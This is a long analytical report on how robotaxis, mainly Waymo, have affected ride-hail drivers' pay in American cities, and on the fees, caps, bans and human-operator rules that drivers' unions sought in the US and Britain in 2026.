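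This is what we would expect if robotaxis were taking the short trips across town. Waymo's average ride in California is only 4.25 miles. Drivers would be left with longer, higher-paying trips, which fits Quartz's report that pay per trip rose in most of these cities. That would harm drivers less than losing trips and getting nothing in their place. But worse traffic would affect the figures in much the same way, and the five-city average doesn't show Los Angeles separately, where waiting had been the main problem in July.

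Quartz reports that hourly base pay fell in Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco, while Gridwise reports that total hourly pay fell in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Bonuses and incentives therefore seem to have made up for lower base pay in Austin. In Phoenix, base pay probably held steady and a cut in these extra payments slightly lowered the total.

Gridwise did not blame robotaxis for all of this. Quartz notes that local supply and demand, the platforms' pricing and the season also contribute. Ryan Green, Gridwise's chief executive, saw "signals" of an effect in specific markets but said it was still early. He expected human drivers to dominate the business for decades.

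### Lower platform fees in 2026

Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* covers the same five cities from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Its main finding is that Uber and Lyft's platform fee rate fell 17.6% in the robotaxi cities and rose 6.9% in the rest of the country. The median fee they kept per trip fell from $2.61 to $2.25 in the robotaxi cities and rose to $3.54 elsewhere.

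Bonuses in those cities rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while incentives, which Gridwise counts separately, fell from $0.41 to $0.18. Together they rose from $0.91 to $1.61. For the driver in the worked example, who has lost 5.32% of trips, an extra 70 cents a trip would bring hourly pay to $24.05, almost exactly what it was before. The match is partly luck, since the trip figures cover one year and the bonus figures cover two, but it suggests that the extra pay was large enough to matter.

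In San Francisco, the platforms' median fee rate fell from 19.0% to 10.2%, and their typical fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Riders paid the same median price, $16.95, in both years, so the $1.46 that the platforms gave up went to drivers or to other trip costs. Drivers there earned 16% more per quarter.

That looks like a platform paying to keep its drivers, as Tunca's argument about commissions would suggest. Competition may have held down fares as well. Uber's median price rose 10.3% nationwide in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*, a separate report on the whole American market. San Francisco's median price for Uber and Lyft rides was the same as it had been two years earlier. (Obi's figures show fares there rising in late 2025, but Obi measured average quotes, while Gridwise measured the median price of actual trips.)

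Drivers elsewhere were doing better too. In the national report, gross pay was $24.41 per working hour, up 7.3% in a year, and pay per trip was a record $15.78. Pay per trip grew at almost the same rate as hourly pay, so trips per hour had more or less stopped falling nationwide. Some of San Francisco's improvement would probably have happened without robotaxis.

### Earning less per hour and more per quarter

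The San Francisco figures conflict less than they appear to, because quarterly earnings depend on both hourly pay and hours worked, and the studies cover different periods.

Hourly pay in July 2025 was 6.9% lower than a year before. If it then grew at the national rate of 7.3%, it would have returned almost exactly to its July 2024 level by the summer of 2026, and the whole 16% gain in quarterly earnings would have come from longer hours. Pay in San Francisco may well have grown faster because the platforms took less. On a typical trip, the money left after the platform fee rose 10.5%, from about $13.85 to $15.31. Even if drivers got all of that money and completed as many trips per hour as before, they would still have needed to work about 5% longer to earn 16% more.

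Average pay can also rise when drivers quit, even if no one's pay goes up. Gridwise compares whole markets, so its 2026 figures may cover different drivers from its 2024 figures. BRG (2025), an analysis on the website of a campaign by the app companies, gives an idea of how many drivers are casual. It reports that nearly 70% of California's app drivers and couriers worked fewer than five hours a week, 12% worked five to ten, another 12% ten to 20, and 7% 20 or more.

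If drivers in each of the first three groups work hours in the middle of their range and the busiest group averages 30, the overall average is about 6.5 hours a week. If three in ten of the least active drivers then quit and nothing else changes, the average rises to about 7.5 hours and average earnings rise by 16%, even though no driver earns more. The drivers who quit had been doing only about 8% of the work. Drivers who install an earnings tracker are probably busier than most, so the effect in Gridwise's data may be smaller, but it could still account for a good part of San Francisco's gain.

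Los Angeles drivers saw no gain. Tidmarsh reported in October 2026, also from Gridwise data, that their hours and overall earnings had dropped. When hours and hourly pay both fall, total earnings fall by more than hourly pay does. If a driver's hourly pay drops 3.7% and the driver also works 10% fewer hours, total pay drops by about 13%.

Whether drivers were harmed by working fewer hours depends on why their hours fell. A driver who logs off early because no requests are coming in has lost income, while one who cuts back after finding a better job may be better off. Citywide averages don't distinguish between the two.

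### Two cities with the same share of robotaxis

Robotaxis alone do not determine drivers' pay. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, relays an estimate by the data company YipitData that robotaxis had 15% of ride-hail bookings by value in both San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix. Their share of rides would be slightly lower, since a Waymo costs more. But the platform fee rate fell 46.3% in San Francisco and only 3.3% in Los Angeles. It fell 12.9% in Phoenix, which had the highest robotaxi share of the three.

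Atlanta makes the pattern even harder to explain. Its fee rate fell 28.7%, the second-largest drop, even though its drivers were complaining about lower incomes. Their union told Axios that higher costs for petrol, insurance and maintenance could be partly to blame. Gridwise measures pay before those costs, so its figures would not show their effect.

Platforms may share their revenue with drivers only where they fear a shortage of them. In Los Angeles, drivers had been spending much more of their time waiting, so Uber and Lyft had little reason to pay extra to attract more. San Francisco may have had fewer spare drivers. This explanation would fit the models, but nobody has tested it on these cities.

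Uber's insurance savings in California could also lower fees or raise pay, even without robotaxis. But both cities are in California, so statewide savings do not easily explain why San Francisco's fee rate fell so much more.

A platform can also change its own pay rules. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) examines what happened when Lyft guaranteed drivers' earnings and gave them clearer information about their pay. Covered drivers' hourly earnings rose by 18.1% to 80.6%, and they spent more hours online. The effect was strongest in the first week, then weakened but did not disappear.

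That range is very wide, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But even the low end is more than twice the largest gap in hourly pay that Gridwise found between a robotaxi city and the whole country, which was about eight percentage points in San Francisco in July 2025. If Uber or Lyft changes its pay rules in one city before another, someone comparing the cities could easily mistake the result for an effect of robotaxis.

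Gridwise warns in its 2026 study that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors. A better test would follow the same drivers before and after Waymo extended its service area, and compare those who worked just inside the new boundary with those just outside it. The platforms have the data to do this. Drivers could still cross the boundary to find work, so the researchers would have to track where they went.

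### Where Waymo's riders came from

How much drivers lose also depends on what Waymo's passengers would have done otherwise. Drivers lose a trip when someone takes a Waymo instead of an Uber, but not when someone takes a Waymo instead of driving their own car.

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) used emailed receipts to follow established Uber riders in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix. It compared 268 people who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never rode in a Waymo. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell 13.8% among the Waymo users and 13.2% among the others. The difference is about a tenth of a ride per person over six months.

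Over the same period, the new Waymo riders' total trips on Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 per person, while the other group's fell from 12.9 to 11.4. The new riders took about 2.5 fewer Uber trips each and about 5 more trips with Waymo or Lyft. At face value, these figures mean that Waymo's rides were mostly additional trips and that Uber's drivers lost very little to them.

There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. The new Waymo riders had been using Uber 72% more than the others, so they were not typical. They were also, by definition, still taking rides in late 2025, whereas some people in the comparison group had probably moved away or stopped using these apps by then, which would lower that group's average. Without Waymo, the 268 adopters might have kept up their Uber trips or taken more, in which case Waymo did take rides from drivers. YipitData describes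 the results as associations, not causal estimates.

Shen and colleagues have stronger evidence of causation, but from a different market. They used records from a large ride-hail platform in Asia that had added robotaxis to its app. Riders who were willing to take either a robotaxi or a car with a human driver got whichever was available, so chance largely decided who rode in a robotaxi. The researchers then compared how the two groups' riding changed.

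People who got a robotaxi took 23.2% more rides per week afterwards. Their ordinary rides also increased, by 10.2% when counting only requests that did not include the robotaxi option. This increase was in the areas where robotaxis operated, and riders took fewer trips on the platform elsewhere.

Some of the additional rides came from rival platforms, as riders who used several apps switched more of their trips to this one where it had robotaxis. But people who used only this platform also took more ordinary rides, which suggests that the robotaxis increased overall demand as well as drawing rides from rivals.

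The 10.2% is encouraging for drivers on that platform, but it is not their net gain because it leaves out trips they lost to robotaxis when riders would have accepted either car. Drivers for other platforms also lost some customers. The study did not measure pay.

The closest American parallel to Uber's Gravity robotaxi is Austin or Atlanta, where riders book Waymos through Uber. Someone who enjoys the ride may use Uber again for an ordinary trip with a human driver. San Francisco riders book through Waymo instead, so any new loyalty goes to a company that has no human drivers. Because the Gravity will be on Uber's own app, Uber's drivers have a better chance of benefiting from the extra demand, at least while the company has few robotaxis.

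### What happened to taxi drivers after Uber arrived

Uber's own arrival is the nearest precedent for robotaxis. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) used American tax records from 2010 to 2016 for self-employed people in the taxi and limousine business. It followed individual drivers who were already working before Uber entered their metropolitan area and traced how their work and earnings changed.

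Taxi drivers with low earnings became more likely to leave after ride-hail arrived, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups lost earnings in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, but the losses were smaller or absent in cities with limits, such as a medallion system.

The study also shows that averages can be badly misleading when the workforce changes. The number of self-employed drivers more than tripled between 2013 and 2016, and many of the newcomers drove only occasionally. New drivers netted an average of $7,190 in 2011 and $2,110 in 2016, both in 2015 dollars. Three-quarters of the 2016 newcomers also earned a wage from another job that year. The average for all drivers would have fallen sharply even if every established driver had earned as much as before. In San Francisco the opposite may be happening, with casual drivers leaving and the average rising.

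Ride-hail drivers may find it harder to adapt to robotaxis than taxi drivers did to Uber. Abraham and colleagues used a tax category that includes Uber and Lyft drivers, so a taxi driver who switched to Uber counts as having stayed in the business, with the Uber earnings included. Many of a taxi driver's skills carried over to Uber, and a driver with a suitable car could start fairly quickly. A driver who loses trips to Waymo cannot switch to driving for Waymo, and there are far fewer depot jobs than driving jobs.

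Uber brought in hundreds of thousands of drivers to compete with taxis within a few years, while a robotaxi company has to buy every car it adds. That gives today's drivers more time than taxi drivers had. But many of the new Uber drivers quit because of low pay, which won't take robotaxis off the road.

The better results in cities with taxi limits don't mean that limiting robotaxis would protect ride-hail drivers. Those limits applied to taxis and did little to stop people from signing up with Uber, except in New York, which also had strict licensing rules for ride-hail drivers. Taxi drivers in those cities may have been less exposed because there were already too few taxis, so Uber mostly served people who couldn't get one. Ride-hail drivers in Los Angeles have no such shortage to protect them, and in 2025 they were already spending more of their time waiting.

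## American drivers' campaigns for fees, limits and human operators

A shortage of drivers may have protected pay in San Francisco, but drivers in most American cities could not rely on a shortage. In 2026, many of them asked politicians for bans, human monitors, caps on fleets, a fee on every robotaxi ride and a fund for people who lose work. Drivers named Waymo in most of these campaigns. Las Vegas was the exception, because Uber was adding other companies' robotaxis to its app there.

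State law probably affected the campaigns' results more than the size of any rally did. Nevada and Georgia already allowed robotaxis, so drivers there needed new restrictions. In Massachusetts the companies needed a new law, and drivers could protect themselves by blocking it.

### Las Vegas, where the target was Uber

Uber began offering Motional's robotaxis to riders in Las Vegas on 13 March 2026. Motional is a self-driving company controlled by Hyundai, and its cars are electric Ioniq 5s. According to Motional (2026), a rider who requested an ordinary UberX might get a robotaxi at no extra cost, but would be notified and could switch to a human-driven car. Riders who wanted a robotaxi could improve their chances in the app's settings. An operator sat behind the wheel at first, and the companies expected to run the cars without one by the end of the year.

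Riders' option to switch to a human driver gives drivers some protection, but probably not much. Uber sends the robotaxi unless the rider objects, and a tourist outside a casino has little reason to wait for another car when the fare is the same.

On the day of the launch, the organiser of a petition called Keep Vegas Human wrote to its supporters about Uber. The message, *Robotaxis Partnering With Uber in Las Vegas This Summer* (Derek P, 2026), says that expanding robotaxis "through the Uber network" raises serious concerns about jobs, safety and accountability. It is about Uber's deal with Amazon's Zoox and does not mention Motional's cars, but it is still the clearest American objection to Uber itself, as opposed to Waymo, made on drivers' behalf that year.

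Derek P's petition, *KEEP VEGAS HUMAN*, is weak evidence of how Uber's drivers felt. It dates from July 2025, more than seven months before the Motional launch, and seems to have had about 85 signatures by June 2026. Anyone could sign it, and the organiser does not claim to be a driver. It also raises concerns well beyond driving, about hotel workers, bartenders and casino dealers.

The petition asks the governor and two mayors for seven things: a 5% cap on robotaxis, 30% of the profits kept in Las Vegas, published figures on vehicles and safety, independent safety audits, local licences and fees, a pause on expansion, and a cap on automation in all service jobs. It does not specify what the 5% is a share of. Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, has 3,530 taxis, and Nakamura (2026), in *Nevada Approved 8,000 Robotaxis in One Meeting. Clark County Has 3,530 Taxis*, estimates that ride-hail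 there amounts to about 15,000 full-time drivers. If the cap were 5% of all taxis, ride-hail vehicles and robotaxis combined, counting one vehicle per full-time driver, it would allow about 975 robotaxis. If it were 5% of taxis and robotaxis only, it would allow about 186.

A cap on vehicles also limits robotaxis less than it appears to, because they work longer hours than people. A robotaxi giving 24 rides a day would give 168 a week, compared with 80 for a full-time driver. At those rates, robotaxis that made up 5% of the vehicles would take about 10% of the trips. Drivers would do better to ask for a cap on rides.

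Meeting the demand for 30% of profits would probably have raised nothing so far. Alphabet's division that includes Waymo is losing money, and Khosrowshahi expects robotaxis to lose money for a few years. A fee on each ride raises money even if the company makes no profit.

A better argument for the demand is the effect on the local economy, which Arjun Lal raised when Zoox arrived. Lal drives for Uber and Lyft and helps lead the coalition Justice for App Workers. The Nevada Independent explains that robotaxi revenue goes to where the company is based, which for Zoox is Foster City, California. Uber's platform fee leaves Las Vegas too, but drivers usually receive more of the fare than Uber does, and they spend much of it where they live. Some robotaxi money also stays in the city. *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxi permits* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Tesla is spending $3.1 million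 on a building in the Las Vegas valley and hiring staff there.

### Nevada's permits

A state body issues Nevada's robotaxi permits, so the mayors could do little for the petitioners. A Clark County spokesperson told Gioino that the county does not authorise robotaxis but has to deal with their effects on its fire service, business licensing and airport.

On 20 August the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) unanimously approved up to 5,000 robotaxis for Tesla in its first 12 months, and up to 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari Services. Moon (2026), in *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service*, lists Uber instead of Aviari, so Aviari presumably holds the permit for Uber's service. The authority's published conditions cover inspections, insurance, fares, crash reports, accessibility and emergency contacts, but not drivers' jobs.

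According to Nakamura, taxi companies and the Livery Operators Association opposed the permits at the hearing. The lawyer Kimberly Maxson-Rushton warned of "oversaturation of the commercial transportation industry". Uber argued for a rule limiting robotaxis to networks that also use human drivers, but the authority's published conditions don't include one. Nakamura's account calls for some caution, because its title gives 8,000 robotaxis, 1,000 more than the state approved. They will not all appear soon either, as Nakamura quotes Tesla engineer Eric Early telling the authority that Tesla would be extremely happy to reach 2,500 in the next year.

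Kelsey Maurine Brickl, a disability campaigner who uses a powered wheelchair, filed an emergency petition in August challenging Waymo's permit, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). Nevada requires robotaxi companies to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles on request, but few have them, and most pay companies with human drivers to provide those trips. Brickl argued that a convenient new technology must not "chip away at the rights of disabled people". Waymo still began charging for rides in September.

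Wheelchair users who cannot board a robotaxi do not benefit from it, although supporters often cite disabled passengers as beneficiaries. Nevada's rule incidentally preserves some work for human drivers until the companies buy their own accessible robotaxis.

By November, drivers in Las Vegas were reporting fewer rides. Michael-Colin Reed told Focal News that his own had dipped because fares had not kept up with inflation, robotaxis had taken part of the market, and passengers cannot tip a driverless car (*California DMV Grounds Waymo Freeway Rides as Robotaxis Multiply in Southern Nevada*, 2026). Whenever someone takes a robotaxi, he said, "Somebody is losing out".

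In late 2025, Obi measured average Bay Area prices of $17.47 for an Uber and $19.69 for a Waymo. A tip of about 13% closes that gap, so the Waymo was already cheaper for a rider who usually tips 15% or 20%.

Bryant Walker Smith, who studies driving automation, replied with a road-safety argument, telling Focal News that people should be concerned about automated driving but "terrified about human driving". He also wanted companies to publish their performance data and discuss the problems they have not solved, which is close to the petition's demand for published figures and outside audits. A supporter of the technology can therefore accept some of the drivers' demands without accepting a cap.

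Despite these campaigns, Uber began sending Motional's cars with nobody behind the wheel on 2 December, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said human drivers would remain important because they can work when robotaxis cannot. He also said robotaxis "have a trajectory to being a more profitable business for us" than rides with human drivers, which supports drivers who suspect that Uber would rather send a robotaxi.

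### Atlanta's proposed fee

Atlanta riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, but drivers directed their campaign at Waymo. Some gathered in Historic Fourth Ward Park on 9 July 2026 to protest against its expansion, and circulated a petition calling for its cars to be regulated. One of them, Bhupendra Chouhan, said he was getting fewer rides and less pay per mile, and his income had fallen 40% since 2020, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026).

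Waymo launched in Atlanta in June 2025, so it was there for only about the last year of that period. It may have made his position worse, but it cannot explain a decline that began earlier. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union, whose case rests on members' accounts, acknowledged fairly openly to Axios that there could be other causes.

On 26 August the union's representative Liza Ramsey asked the city council for an impact fee of 50 cents to $1 on every robotaxi ride. The money would go into a transition fund to pay for job training, grants and other help for displaced drivers. The union also wanted a ban on robotaxi pickups at the airport, caps on the number of robotaxis, and more data from the companies.

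The fee would raise between $500,000 and $1 million per million rides, but Waymo had probably not given that many in Atlanta by the spring. Axios reports that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there without a human driver by the end of March. If about half of those miles were driven without passengers and the average ride was 4.25 miles, as in California, Waymo gave about 635,000 rides, and the fee would have raised roughly $320,000 to $635,000 in the service's first nine months.

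Gridwise put drivers' average pay at $15.78 a trip nationwide in the second quarter of 2026. For each trip a robotaxi took from a driver, the fund would receive an amount equivalent to 3% to 6% of the driver's lost pay. A full-time driver who does 80 trips a week does about 4,000 a year, so the fund would collect $2,000 to $4,000 a year for each full-time driver replaced by robotaxis. If only half of robotaxi rides replaced drivers' trips, the fund would have twice as much for each replaced driver.

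That could pay for a short course, but not for a year's rent while someone looks for other work. The fee would also do little to slow the spread of robotaxis. A dollar is about 5% of the average Waymo fare in the Bay Area, where people were already paying more for a Waymo than for an Uber.

According to Axios, Waymo has offered to create a $20 million support fund for displaced drivers and argues that its growth will create new jobs supporting the cars. How generous the offer is depends on how many cities share the money. In Atlanta alone, even a $1 fee would take more than 20 years to raise $20 million at the pace of those first nine months. If Waymo provides about 680,000 rides a week nationwide, as its California figures suggest, a national fee of 50 cents to $1 would raise the same amount in roughly seven to 14 months. The fee would also bring in more money as the fleet grew, while a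 fixed fund would be split among more drivers.

Uber was more sympathetic to the union than Waymo, at least in public. It supports a managed system with both human-driven and driverless cars, and a transition strategy for displaced drivers. Khosrowshahi said in June that Uber was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, partly to protect the earnings of its existing drivers, and has said drivers in both cities are making more money.

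Slower recruitment can help existing drivers. If robotaxis take 5% of drivers' trips and the number of drivers also falls by 5%, those who remain have as much work as before. But slower recruitment does nothing for people who wanted to start driving, and Uber can resume recruiting at any time. A fund written into law would be harder to take away.

Uber also has a direct interest in how the fee is designed, because an Atlanta fee would apply to rides that Uber sells until Waymo moves to its own app in January 2028.

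Axios did not report a vote on the proposals. Georgia law broadly permits self-driving vehicles, and some of what the union wants requires state action. An airport ban may be easier to get. Atlanta's drivers were asking both city and airport officials for one, which would protect one of their most reliable sources of rides. In Nevada, robotaxis may not serve Harry Reid International Airport until Clark County's aviation department agrees, even though the county has no say over robotaxi permits.

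### Pennsylvania, Oregon, New York and Massachusetts

About 100 people rallied outside Philadelphia's City Hall on 12 May, afraid that Waymo would destroy thousands of taxi and ride-hail jobs. WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city’s lack of power over driverless cars* (2026) reports that the city had little power to regulate the cars, which was also Clark County's problem. So the coalition of drivers, unions and religious leaders, with several council members, asked Pennsylvania's transport department to hold Waymo back, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). "Progress for the sake of progress is not enough," said council member Nina Ahmad. Waymo was still testing its cars in the city, so drivers had lost little income, if any, when the coalition acted.

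In September 2026, Drivers Union Oregon, an association of people who drive for Uber, Lyft and other apps, ran an online appeal to state lawmakers titled *2026 Sept Drivers Say Waymo Hell No* (2026). The title names only Waymo, but a law against robotaxis in general would also keep out the ones Uber plans to offer. Such a flat refusal leaves the drivers little room to bargain over a fee or a cap later.

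Early in 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxi services outside New York City, then withdrew the plan. Taxi workers had opposed it, but the withdrawal alone does not establish that they were the reason. Drivers also protested in New York City, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026). The withdrawal most directly benefited drivers in the rest of the state, where the services would have started.

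Massachusetts had the longest campaign. According to MASSterList, a newsletter on state politics, about 25 states have their own rules for self-driving vehicles, but Massachusetts does not. A 2016 executive order allows testing in the state. Early in 2026 a legislative committee was considering several bills to legalise the vehicles, and Waymo's representatives had visited lawmakers in January.

The unions' campaigns began well before the CES unveiling. In June 2025 the Teamsters (2025), whose members include truck and delivery drivers, rallied for a bill that would require a human operator in every self-driving vehicle, and against a rival bill backed by Waymo. The next month the App Drivers Union and a Teamsters local rallied in Boston on the day of a four-hour council hearing, according to GBH (2025). Steve South of the Teamsters said ride-hail jobs were "under attack by Waymo". By October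 the Teamsters (2025) were rallying with a coalition called Labor United Against Waymo for a city ordinance on robotaxi companies.

Waymo told Boston that critics underestimate how many people it takes to run the service. Its representative also said residents would not switch to driverless rides "overnight" and that Waymo was meant as an additional option, not a replacement for Uber and Lyft. Councillor Sharon Durkan replied that Waymo had already taken a large part of the market in other cities, according to Government Technology. Durkan's argument is stronger. Waymo does employ people, but probably far fewer than the drivers needed for the same rides, and an additional option can still take a tenth of the trips even if it replaces nobody overnight.

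The campaign was still going in October 2026. *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that drivers' unions rallied in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and that several groups warned a committee there about the economic and safety risks of self-driving vehicles.

Delay helps drivers in Massachusetts in a way it does not in Nevada or Georgia, because no paid robotaxi service takes their trips while the legislature debates. The unions therefore benefit even if their own bill never passes. But a single state law could open every city to robotaxis at once, and drivers who have campaigned only to keep them out may have no fee or fund ready to propose for that law.

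### A person in every robotaxi

The Massachusetts unions' bill would require a human operator in self-driving vehicles that carry passengers or goods. Its sponsor, Representative Steve Owens, said it "isn't just about jobs". In The Boston Globe's *Driverless car policy facing union, industry traffic jam* (2025), Chiem Klot, who had driven for Uber for nine years, said he had once taken a bleeding passenger with a piece of metal in his neck to hospital, and had also driven women in labour there. He said a Waymo cannot react to such situations.

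Klot is right that nobody in a robotaxi can press on a passenger's wound or notice that the passenger has stopped answering, although the car can drive to a hospital and a remote worker can call ahead. But such trips are rare and an ambulance is usually the better choice, so they are a weak reason to pay a second person on every ordinary ride.

In 2026, the Minneapolis council debated a similar rule that would require paid, licensed drivers to monitor robotaxis, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). The monitors would sit in the cars and earn at least a minimum wage, Rogelberg reports in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (2026). The council advanced the ordinance and scheduled a final vote for 1 October. The mayor had criticised the measure and could veto it, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote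 on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

A rule like this would remove most of the saving from doing without a driver. If the monitor earns $16 an hour, they add $16 to the cost of each ride when a robotaxi gives 24 rides in 24 hours, or $12 when it gives them in 18 hours. Human drivers earn an average of $15.78 a trip and supply their own cars.

Few companies would want to run a large service on those terms, so the rule would work much like a ban, which may be what some supporters want. It would protect current drivers by keeping robotaxis away, but it would create hardly any monitor jobs.

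If companies did comply, monitoring might be a better job than driving for some people. A monitor gets paid while waiting and has no car to maintain. The driver in the earlier utilisation example netted $15 an hour, slightly less than the hypothetical monitor. But monitors would probably have to work fixed shifts, and companies could meet the requirement without hiring the drivers who lost trips. A monitor could also help passengers with luggage or a wheelchair ramp if the job included it.

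Unless the law requires a human operator, robotaxi companies keep one only temporarily. In Las Vegas, Motional's operators worked on Uber's service for less than nine months before the companies removed them.

### Whom each measure would protect

The measures differ in which drivers they help and in who can end them.

| Measure | Who would benefit | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | All drivers, including occasional ones | Until lawmakers lift it or the companies meet its conditions |
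| Human operator | Current drivers if the cost keeps robotaxis out, or else the people hired as operators | As long as the law stands |
| Cap on robotaxis | All drivers, though less as the cap rises | Until a regulator or legislature raises it |
| Airport ban | Drivers who rely on airport trips | Until the airport agrees to let robotaxis in |
| Fee per ride | Whoever receives the money, and other drivers only if it discourages robotaxis | As long as robotaxis carry passengers |
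| Fixed fund | Drivers who qualify | Until the money runs out |

A ban protects the most drivers, but it also prevents the most robotaxi rides, so it is the measure most open to objections about road safety. Insurers' researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers in the same places. If other companies' robotaxis prove as safe, a ban would protect drivers' incomes but allow injuries that robotaxis would have prevented. The same objection applies to a human-operator rule if it keeps most robotaxis off the road, but not to a fee that barely changes the number of rides.

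Many calls for a ban are also conditional. *Keep Our Streets Human*, Action Network's petition against Waymo, demands a nationwide ban on testing and commercial service "until" its conditions are met. SEIU 1021's conditions, set in San Francisco in March, covered safety, transparency and emergency coordination as well as jobs. A company can meet most of those conditions by improving its cars. In November, California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways until it could show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles reliably. That restriction may give drivers more long trips for a while, but it will end when the software is good enough, regardless of what drivers earn.

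Regulators can raise caps faster than drivers expect. Tesla's first Nevada permit allowed ten cars, as Gioino reported on 19 August, and the next day the state approved 5,000. Zoox, which had been limited to 65 cars and free rides, was allowed 100 cars and paid rides in July. Nevada was using its limits to introduce robotaxis gradually, not to reserve work for people. A cap in a statute would be harder to change, and a bill in Washington, D.C. would set one at 200 vehicles per operator, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). Because that cap would apply to each company separately, the total could still grow as more companies arrived.

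A fund has the opposite difficulty: someone has to decide who qualifies, and ride-hail drivers often cannot prove that robotaxis caused their losses. How the money is divided would also matter a great deal. In California, only 7% of app drivers and couriers work 20 hours a week or more. If a fund paid every driver the same amount, the busiest 7% would get 7% of the money. If it paid by hours worked, they would get about a third, based on the earlier assumptions about how long each group works.

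Basing payments on hours worked seems fairer, since full-time drivers have the most income to lose. Uber and Lyft already have the records needed to do this. The Atlanta union's request for more data would help too, if it covered drivers' earnings as well as robotaxi rides. City officials could then judge drivers' losses without relying on screenshots from a WhatsApp group.

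## Britain: private-hire drivers, black cabs and the unions

In 2026, British drivers' groups asked for much the same protection as American ones, but before any driverless taxi was taking their trips. London's first paid self-driving service opened in September with a licensed driver in every car. British unions therefore had a chance to influence the rules before the cars ran without drivers, though they had no local losses to cite.

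### Why London noticed a car meant for San Francisco

TaxiPoint told London's taxi trade in January that the Lucid robotaxi would launch first in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the companies had announced no British launch. City AM still treated the car as London news, which was reasonable at the time. The British government had promised robotaxi services in the capital by the spring, according to *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026). Uber had a partnership with Wayve, and Waymo was preparing its own London service. Uber drivers in London could expect to share the app with robotaxis within months, though not with the Lucid. Uber and Wayve chose the Ford Mustang Mach-E for London.

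The spring deadline passed without a launch. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that Transport for London (TfL), the mayor's transport authority, had refused to write the guidelines the companies needed. Kersley spoke to people inside TfL and the companies and found that infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall also played a part. The national government had changed too. Keir Starmer's ministers had agreed an accelerated timetable in 2025, but Andy Burnham's team seemed uneasy about the pace, according to Wright (2026) in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*.

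### Paid rides with a driver at the wheel

Uber and Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September, but their cars are not yet robotaxis in the strict sense because each still has a driver. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed the cars as ordinary private-hire vehicles. A licensed private-hire driver must therefore sit at the wheel, be ready to intervene, and remain legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software drives.

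TfL approved up to 15 supervised robocabs for a year, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Kersley counted 12 at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. If 15 cars each gave 24 rides a day, as Waymo's do in California, they would provide about 2,500 rides a week, roughly the work of 30 full-time drivers. But each ride still needs a licensed driver, so the service doesn't reduce the number of drivers needed. When Uber sends a Wayve car, the driver who would otherwise have got the request loses a fare, but the driver in the Wayve car works that trip.

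The service still used drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*. Lyft's ride-hail app Freenow and the Chinese company Baidu had been testing cars in the borough of Brent since July, also with safety operators. They expect to carry the public in 2027 but haven't said whether those rides will be driverless. Uber hasn't given a date for removing its drivers either. Its head of autonomous mobility, Sarfraz Maredia, said the approval process "is still playing out", according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026).

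### Who can take the driver out

Since 15 May 2026, when part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force, companies in Britain have been able to apply for an Automated Passenger Services permit, which allows them to run a paid driverless service. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency issues the permits for the national government, but if the service resembles a taxi or private-hire service, the local licensing authority (TfL in London) must consent first. By mid-October, none of the three prospective operators (Uber with Wayve, Waymo, and Freenow with Baidu) had submitted a formal application.

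London can therefore refuse consent, which Philadelphia and Clark County cannot do, but TfL can use this power only once per permit. Its strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the London Assembly that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". Wright reports that TfL may be able to negotiate terms such as the number of cars and where they operate before it consents, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce the agreement. This is a weakness for drivers, because a company could promise to limit its fleet or pay into a transition fund, and TfL could not withdraw the permit if the company broke its promise.

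The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) proposes moving these powers to TfL, which would issue and withdraw permits and cap fleets once the full Act takes effect. The government has scheduled that for the second half of 2027. The committee said it had not heard enough evidence that London should welcome the services. Its chair, Caroline Russell, wrote that private-hire drivers were "desperately worried for their livelihoods" and that TfL should seek a fair transition and funding for them.

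The committee can only make recommendations. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, has more influence, and by November he was lobbying for TfL to have more powers. He raised the possibility of a cap, partly to protect taxi and private-hire drivers' livelihoods, but did not propose a number.

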